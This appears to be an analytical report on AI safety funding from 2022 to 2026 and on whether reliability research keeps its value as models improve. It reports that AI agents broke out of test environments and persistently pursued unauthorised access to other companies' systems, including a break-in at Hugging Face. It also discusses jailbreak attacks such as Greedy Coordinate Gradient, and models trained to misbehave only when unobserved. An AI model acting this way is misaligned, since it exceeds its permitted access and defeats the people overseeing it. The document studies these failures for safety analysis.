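The companies' outside grants are easier to trace but small. In late 2023 a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, and OpenAI separately announced another $10 million. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

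Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. That is 40 to 50 times what the main philanthropic funders will commit to AI safety in the whole year. The $65 billion is money raised, not money spent, and some of it will pay for safety research. Even so, safety funding could triple again and still be small next to the cost of building the systems.

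### FTX and ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a flawed test of how impressive but unreliable AI affects safety funding, because one of the field's biggest donors had collapsed 19 days earlier. It otherwise looks like a good test, since ChatGPT reached a huge audience and became notorious for making things up.

The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many donations from the three months before the bankruptcy.

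The four main funds gave about $117 million in 2022, including about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, and $80 million in 2023. Most of the fall came from the loss of FTX's money. The other three funds gave about $85 million in 2022, so they also gave slightly less in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy's spending dropped by more than a third, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose from about $7 million to $30 million.

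The fall in Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't necessarily mean it lost interest, because it often awards several years of funding at once, which makes its annual totals uneven. In 2021, for example, it awarded a research centre $11 million over five years. But its total for 2024, about $88 million, was hardly higher than in 2023. If ChatGPT persuaded philanthropists that AI was dangerous, they took about two years to fund much more safety work.

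Governments and companies reacted faster. The UK taskforce, OpenAI's computing pledge, the first international summit and both $10 million company funds all came within about a year of ChatGPT. Many of the politicians had thought little about AI before, while Open Philanthropy had funded safety work for years and had less to learn from ChatGPT. Governments were probably responding to what ChatGPT could do, and its errors evidently didn't reassure them enough to keep them from acting.

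### After GPT-5 disappointed people

Expectations for GPT-5 had long been high, but when OpenAI released it in August 2025, many users thought it only slightly better than what they already had. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued on X that the "doomers" had been wrong. He wrote that they had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. Other sceptics in Washington made similar remarks.

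Sacks's argument was mostly about competition between companies, and he said little about unreliability. Still, this is the best available test of whether a disappointing model makes people relax. If it does, grants, hiring or legislation should have slowed in the following months.

The grants didn't slow. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) lists a $28.7 million Coefficient grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI in September 2025. Redwood Research received $36.6 million in November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Together, the two grants exceed what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2024, by the overview's narrow definition.

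FAR.AI also planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026). The announcement describes the backing as diverse, but Coefficient's grant seems to account for nearly all of it. Support for FAR.AI after GPT-5 was therefore mainly one foundation's decision, and is weak evidence of how other donors felt.

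AI safety legislation didn't slow either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, but he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5 came out. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December.

This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from GPT-5. Coefficient had probably been considering the September grant for months. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June, and Hochul insisted on changes before signing. Monthly figures for the whole field don't exist, so the annual total could easily hide a brief dip. But a lasting loss of interest should have affected the 2026 budgets, and those grew faster than ever.

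The US government had already become less supportive of AI safety before GPT-5. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, in his first days back in office. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June. The election had brought about this change, though someone who saw only the remarks of August 2025 might blame it on a disappointing model.

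Some of the field's opponents even complained that it had too much money. Fortune (2025) reported that in November Sacks said on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She calculated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Her total covers many years and includes groups that campaign for regulation, so it doesn't belong in the annual series.

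The largest new political fund that August, Leading the Future, opposes most regulation of AI. It started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its founders must have been planning it before they saw how people received GPT-5, so it too is poor evidence of complacency.

### Mythos and the agent incidents

Funding grew most in 2026, when models became much better at hacking and agents broke out of their test environments. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That matched the foundation's commitments for all of 2025. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, the other eleven months will average about $59 million.

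Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants attributes the urgency to rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' fast-growing revenue and his own daily use of AI, rather than to the incidents, although the timing suggests that they frightened donors into giving. He also wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donations. He mentions the Hugging Face break-in only because Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate it.

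Coefficient had also sped up its grantmaking in the spring, before the break-in became public. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Only 12 days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the institute he founded to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A few very large grants can also distort a monthly total. If August's commitments included the $160 million for Resolution, that grant made up 45% of them.

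Coefficient's largest funding increases came when agents became useful to its own staff, and budgets were much smaller in the years when systems were clumsier. This is perhaps the best evidence in the funding record for the complacency claim, because a funder that gives more because AI works well would presumably have given more in earlier years if AI had worked well then.

But the same foundation began funding AI safety about ten years ago. Berger told Smith that the idea seemed weird to most people then, and that his colleagues justified it as a small chance of an enormous outcome. A donor who reasons this way can ignore the failures of current systems, at least when deciding whether to give at all. Such donors were rare, which is why the same few names recur in the grant records.

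Large new funders were still rare in 2026. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, all the largest funders had been working on AI safety since before ChatGPT. Most of the newer ones are small. Lightcone Commons planned to give about $20 million in its first round, partly with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Astralis Foundation, in collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. So far, the incidents and the years of embarrassing errors seem to have led existing donors to give more but brought in few large new ones.

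The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could change this. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but much of that is for purposes other than preventing severe harm. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, describes $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers model safety along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The totals above exclude the foundation because it hasn't published a figure for its safety spending.

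### Summits and laws

International attention to AI safety peaked early. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from AI. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 focused much more on investment, and neither the US nor the UK signed its declaration. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, took AI's impact as its theme.

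AI became considerably more reliable over this period. If reliability alone decided how much attention safety received, concern about safety at the summits should have grown. A change of government in Washington and fear of falling behind China better explain why it fell.

American states, by contrast, passed safety laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers. The audits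 begin in 2028.

All three laws deal mainly with severe harm, so legislators were not simply reacting to invented citations and bad customer service. California and New York acted before the incidents of 2026. Illinois's governor signed the month the Hugging Face break-in came to light, but the legislature had passed the bill before then. The incidents therefore can't have caused these laws, though they may make the laws harder to repeal.

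The clearest reaction to the incidents came from investigators and, later, the White House. The official inquiries all came after the incidents. In early October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump had created the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned the official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents.

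*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives that account of the meeting. It shows how far the administration had moved by the autumn, after mocking safety fears the year before. But asking for a report takes little commitment, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes Vance promoting an agreement with AI companies in late September and stressing that the administration would rather work with them than regulate them.

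The midterm elections make the change harder to interpret. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026 and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act". Hashim thinks the group failed to foresee incidents like those of 2026 and the resulting backlash, which left voters overwhelmingly in favour of regulation.

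Hashim also describes a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future, but the recent sums he lists don't yet approach the $28.4 million that Leading the Future had spent in total. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, Public First gave $3 million to support the California politician Scott Wiener, and the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Anthropic, which backs Public First and markets itself as the careful company, may gain commercially from rules that burden its rivals more.

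### What else could explain the rise?

Coefficient Giving has become richer and more ambitious in every field, not only AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025 and money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna more than doubled to over $200 million. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. They grew about as fast as its AI safety grants in 2025, and at least some of the growth in both must come from having more money to give.

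Growth in total giving can't fully explain the increase. If total giving was about $1 billion in 2025, AI safety's share rose from roughly a quarter to a third in one year, so Coefficient was favoring AI over other causes as well as spending more on everything. The comparison is harder for 2026 because the figures are inconsistent. Berger expected to give away $2 billion across all causes, and TNW reports that about half of that is for global health charities. More than $1 billion for AI safety would leave nothing for biosecurity or farm animals. Perhaps some totals count multi-year promises while others count payments, or the plans grew after Berger spoke.

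Donors' wealth also depends increasingly on AI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the $965 billion valuation reported when the company filed to go public, 5% would be worth about $48 billion. Only part of this will go to AI safety, but even a small part would exceed everything the field has received so far.

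Many things affected safety funding, so the record can't show how much of the change was due to unreliability. We can't observe what funding would have been if AI had been reliable from the start. Suppose funding grew threefold. If it would have grown fivefold with reliable AI, then unreliability cut funding by 40%, even though spending rose. If it would only have doubled, because no clumsy agents would have been caught breaking into other companies' systems, then unreliability raised funding by half.

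Safety funding was flat in the two years after ChatGPT's release, when people talked constantly about AI's errors, and rose sharply once systems became more useful and more dangerous. This rules out the crudest version of the claim, that a technology's repeated failures deprive safety research of money. It also gives little support to the idea that everyday mistakes make people more concerned about safety.

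Unreliability could still cut safety funding for reasons that have little to do with beliefs about danger. If agents stay too unreliable for the work investors expect of them, AI companies could lose much of their value, and donors who hold their shares would have less to give. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent cited Claude's estimate of 10% and added that the true chance might be higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI.

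A fall of that size would shrink the $48 billion to less than $10 billion. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, because safety money would be worth less if AI stalled. That is reasonable if the stall lasts, but if it ends after two or three years, safety organisations could lay off researchers shortly before systems become dependable enough that those researchers are needed.

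## Does work on today's failures make later systems safer?

Time and money improve safety only if the resulting work still matters once AI systems are more capable. An engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing citations may be fixing a fault that the next model won't have. The fix may also persuade a hospital to use the chatbot for more important work. Both possibilities lower relevance (R), the part of the formula that can't be measured in money or time.

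### Does reliability research just bring deployment forward?

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten research areas by how much they help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Robustness, the ability to cope with conditions that differ from those in training, got one out of ten, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, got eight. Critch expected companies to work on robustness without encouragement because they can't sell products that break whenever conditions change.

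A commenter asked Critch whether he was assuming that companies release a technology as soon as it reaches a certain level of reliability. Critch replied that he more or less was. He thought reliability influenced real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor was roughly right. On that assumption, research on reliability "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

Suppose a company releases a system once it works 99.9% of the time (three nines), and the system's reliability improves by half a nine a year. A research advance that adds another half a nine brings the release forward by a year, but the system is no more reliable on release day than it would have been without the advance.

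The commenter thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a system starts with two nines of reliability and one point for speed on a similar scale, and each rises by half a point a year. If the company releases the system when the total reaches six, the release comes after three years, with reliability at 3.5 nines. The same research advance would bring the release forward by only six months and raise reliability at release to 3.75 nines.

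Critch's model fits driverless taxis fairly well, because an operator can't start until the cars are good enough. It fits AI laboratories badly, because they already use unreliable agents, so research can't make that use start sooner. Research can make using the agents more dependable, though people may respond by delegating more to them. A commenter in *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* describes an "alignment uncanny valley", where failures are rare enough to tempt people into trusting models with critical systems.

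The required level of reliability can also rise. Critch argues that research can make a regulator's demand look reasonable, since a company can easily dismiss a demand if the methods needed to meet it are ten years away, but not if they are one year away. A good method for making agents ask before they delete anything could therefore lead to a stricter rule as well as an earlier release.

The other reply to Critch is that dependable behaviour is part of safety. He calculates that if people carry out an AI operation a million times, each one must be about 99.99994% safe for even a 55% chance that none goes disastrously wrong. Reaching that level will take a great deal of reliability research. An agent that notices it is in an unfamiliar situation and asks for help is more reliable and less dangerous.

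Whether this work makes later systems safer depends largely on which kind of reliability it improves. Work on persistence and work on restraint can conflict, as they seem to have done in GPT-6.1 Astra. Critch's score of one out of ten seems reasonable for work on persistence, which customers will pay for anyway, but it is too low for work on restraint.

### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the worry much further in *AI Safety*, where they argue that safety measures could make an eventual catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

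Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

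If all four premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

The first premise is the most doubtful. If the risk of a catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is about 63%, and it passes 99% after roughly 460 years. If the risk starts at 10% a year but halves every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 19%. Catastrophe is inevitable only if the annual risk does not fall fast enough.

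Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can reliably keep up with the danger from more powerful systems. They argue that every safety measure depends on fallible people and machines, so its reliability is limited. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by accident. And even if safety keeps up with danger on average, random variation means it will sometimes fall behind.

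These are good reasons to doubt that the risk can fall to zero. But if safety work reduced it to 0.01% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 years, and a delay that long would be worth a great deal. Two of the three philosophers also leave room for survival in another paper. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve AI reaching a plateau.

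Tamlyn Hunt reaches a related conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He thinks any solution will be only probabilistic, so efforts to make AI safer encourage companies to build ever more powerful systems, and he calls for a global pause. Jan Leike, who was then leading safety work at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are good enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose work Hunt relies on, thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%, which would still be worth having.

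The third premise fails for some measures. One objection, made in a comment on *AI Safety*, is that many people who fear extinction mainly want to pause or halt development, which is more like bringing the climber down than giving her chalk. Other measures resemble a safety net. For example, isolating a company's test computers limits what a misbehaving agent can reach and does little to make the agent more powerful.

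Cappelen and colleagues reply that a net may also change when failures happen. Suppose damage grows with the square of the year. A failure in year five would do 25 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come in year two or year eight would do 34 on average. This is a reason to check how a net affects timing, but not to expect every net to do harm.

### Do people learn from the first fall?

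The second premise may be wrong to treat the first failure as a guide to how well everything will go. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much bigger, but letting the village burn for that reason would be absurd. They accept this conclusion if the later attacks will happen whatever anyone does, but they doubt that AI is like that, because an early disaster might prevent a later one.

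We can put this in numbers. Suppose an early failure would kill d people and a later one, otherwise certain, would kill D. If the early failure lowers the chance of the later one by s, the expected deaths are d + (1 − s)D. If people prevent the early failure and learn nothing, the expected deaths are D. Letting the early failure happen is therefore better only when

s > d / D

If the early failure killed 10,000 people and the later one killed 10 million, s would only have to exceed 0.1%. That low threshold makes the argument look strong, but if people learn nothing from early failures, s is zero and the early failure only adds 10,000 deaths.

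This is a problem for Cappelen and colleagues, who doubt that institutions can learn from failures quickly enough to keep up with AI. An early disaster is useful only if it changes what people do next. Unlike the climber with a broken ankle, an AI company can keep going after a failure. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, then continued.

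People learned something from that incident, at least for a while, since GPT-6 Astra never attempted a break-in when OpenAI simulated the test. The original break-in killed nobody, so companies can evidently learn without 10,000 deaths. Measures that prevent disasters but leave near misses visible avoid most of the problem. The worrying measures are those that hide near misses, such as training a model until it misbehaves only when nobody is watching.

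### Which faults disappear as models improve?

Work on a fault loses most of its long-term value if bigger models would have fixed the fault anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check whether they would. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models, and used each model's value on that combination as a measure of its general capability. This measure captured about 71% of the variation in the scores.

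Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on various safety tests and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100% means it is always the less safe one. They treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
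|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
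| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measure general capability. A company can raise its score on these tests by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Researchers are similarly tempted when they apply for grants. Some of the more than $1.3 billion that philanthropists will probably commit in 2026 may therefore fund work that counts as safety research but has little relevance to safety.

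The answer can depend on the choice of scoring rule. Calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation because it also rewards accuracy. Someone who compared models by Brier score might think their calibration had improved when it was mostly their accuracy that had.

Some of the correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA and −63% to 8% for human-written jailbreaks. We can be confident that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, but not that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families.

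A high correlation also doesn't prove that a line of research is pointless. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI on tasks that people can't fully judge. Ren and colleagues criticise work on it partly because scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise with capability. GPQA's creators said its difficulty made it suitable for experiments in which people try to get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do. A model's own score on GPQA doesn't measure whether those experiments succeed.

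Rabanser and colleagues later found that agents' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability, so better models don't automatically become consistent. Research on consistency is therefore worth doing separately by Ren and colleagues' standard, but it may still be a poor use of safety money by Critch's, because customers want consistency and companies can afford to fund the research. Safety work has the most lasting value on problems that neither bigger models nor commercial demand would have solved.

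### Accidents or wrong aims?

The value of reliability research also depends on how more capable systems will fail. Greater consistency would prevent accidents caused by erratic behavior, but it would make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous.

Hägele and colleagues tried to find out which is more likely by measuring how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between attempts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about behaviour, such as a model's attitude to being disconnected.

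Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also need more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were still more inconsistent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

On easy questions, inconsistent error made up a smaller share of total error in bigger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, its share tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their consistent error fell faster than their inconsistent error, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

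Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen training goals, because a model that learns a flawed goal perfectly will be consistently wrong, and greater capability won't help. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the experiments couldn't show how common such failures would be.

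### Why critics thought the result was overstated

The blogger RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't measure how dangerous the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, but it is nearly always right, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. He adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones, and that the paper basically assumes that models don't deliberately deceive people.

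In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also said that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts. The paper now uses "error-incoherence".

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. Perhaps a short argument can justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can justify several. The variety in answers would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

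Another limitation, which matters a great deal for agents that break rules, is that the measure counts rare failures as mostly inconsistent, even if the agent carries out each one with great determination. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if the agent breaks into another system and 0, the right answer, if it doesn't. If the agent breaks in on a fraction p of attempts, the mean squared error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. The inconsistent share of the error is therefore 1 − p, which is 44% for an agent that breaks in 56% of the time and 99% for one that does so 1% of the time.

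So researchers can't tell from a high share whether a failure was a rare accident or a rare but purposeful attack. They have to look at what the agent does within a single attempt. In the 2026 incidents, agents kept working towards unauthorised access over many steps, which looks much more like pursuing a goal than getting distracted.

Even an incoherent system can be dangerous if it is capable enough. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, proposed the hot mess idea in 2023. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that uses only 20% of it coherently would then score 20, higher than the 8 scored by a system with a capability of 10 that uses 80% coherently.

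Taking a majority vote over several attempts can reduce random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose an agent gets each task right on 70% of independent attempts. If it tries five times and the majority answer wins, it is right about 84% of the time. But if it always gets the same 30% of tasks wrong, voting leaves it at 70%. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern with o4-mini, where combining several answers reduced the variance but not the bias. They also point out that this rarely works for actions in the world, since an action such as deleting a database can't be undone and tried again.

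Reliability research therefore clearly helps prevent accidents, but it can't replace work on what systems aim for. The evidence in The Hot Mess doesn't justify moving much effort from one to the other. Most of that evidence comes from questions with known answers, and the agents that caused trouble in 2026 were far more capable than the models in the experiments.

### Is early time worth as much as late time?

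Some safety work has to wait until dangerous systems exist, or nearly exist. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "endgame safety" and says he wouldn't be surprised if it made up 90% of the useful hours of safety work. Researchers will have to rush through it whether advanced AI arrives in five years or fifty. But he thinks extra time helps with some conceptual work and with explaining the problem to the wider field, because both take years however many people do them.

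If 90% of useful work happens at the end, lengthening the early period by half adds only 5% to the total. That calculation assumes that early and late hours of work are interchangeable, which they may not be. Enrico Fermi thought of control rods before he built the first nuclear reactor, and they worked as he had planned. A critic of Byrnes replied that turning the idea into working rods probably took more than 99% of the effort. Even so, the search for the idea needed to start before the reactor was running.

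*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists several reasons people give for thinking faster AI progress is safer. One is that faster work now may make later progress smoother, or force it to be slower. Another is that safety research may work best just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case the ideal plan is to get as close as possible, then stop and do the research. A third is that early safety research may be so useless that delay gains little. Grace doesn't endorse these reasons, and argues that people should take slowing down seriously.

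*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours a version of the plan to get close and then stop. Under many of its assumptions, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and pause briefly before full deployment. It also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan depends on developers stopping, and the pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks or months.

The delay caused by unreliability begins after a system has first shown a dangerous ability, so researchers can study that ability directly instead of guessing about it. That should make an extra year from unreliability more useful than an extra year before the ability exists. The advantage is smaller if outside researchers have no access to the system, or if the company replaces it before they finish studying it. Developers also learn from the same failures, so safety researchers may get more relevant evidence but less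 time to use it.

### Work that lasted and work that didn't

Some tests have already lost most of their value as separate measures of robustness. Researchers designed ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, to fool the best language models of its time. ImageNet-A did something similar with difficult photographs. Ren and colleagues think both may once have measured a distinct kind of robustness, but their correlations with general capability have since reached 81.5% for ANLI and 97.9% for ImageNet-A. Anyone who spent years on special fixes for those examples was largely working on a problem that bigger models would have solved.

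Research on deliberate attacks has stayed useful for longer. Before chatbots became popular, researchers learned to calculate tiny changes to a picture that made a vision model misread it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a later attack on language models, uses a related method to find a string of text that makes a model answer harmful requests. Models did not clearly become more resistant to either attack as they became more capable. Studying the attacks on pictures would have prepared someone well for the attacks on text.

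Research on human supervisors has stayed useful even longer. The 1993 experiment on people watching engine gauges still helps explain why programmers miss an AI agent's mistakes, because people have changed much less than machines. Waymo's safety case also stayed useful as its fleet grew. By contrast, the training that kept GPT-6 Astra within its limits didn't fully carry over to the next model. Methods for containing and monitoring systems and investigating their failures seem to stay useful longer than most attempts to correct one model's behaviour.

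As a rough illustration of the effect on R, suppose that if AI had been reliable from the start, 30% of safety work would have gone to faults that would disappear anyway as models improved, and that visible blunders raise this share to 50%. If the remaining work is equally useful in both cases, R is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If real failures make the remaining work 40% more useful, R is exactly 1, and if they make it 60% more useful, R is about 1.14.

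These percentages are guesses, but an R somewhat above 1 is plausible for work on containment and monitoring, where the incidents of 2026 gave researchers real cases to study. R is probably well below 1 for work on invented citations and similar mistakes. R is also likely higher inside the laboratories than outside, since outside researchers can't learn from a break-in that a company doesn't disclose.
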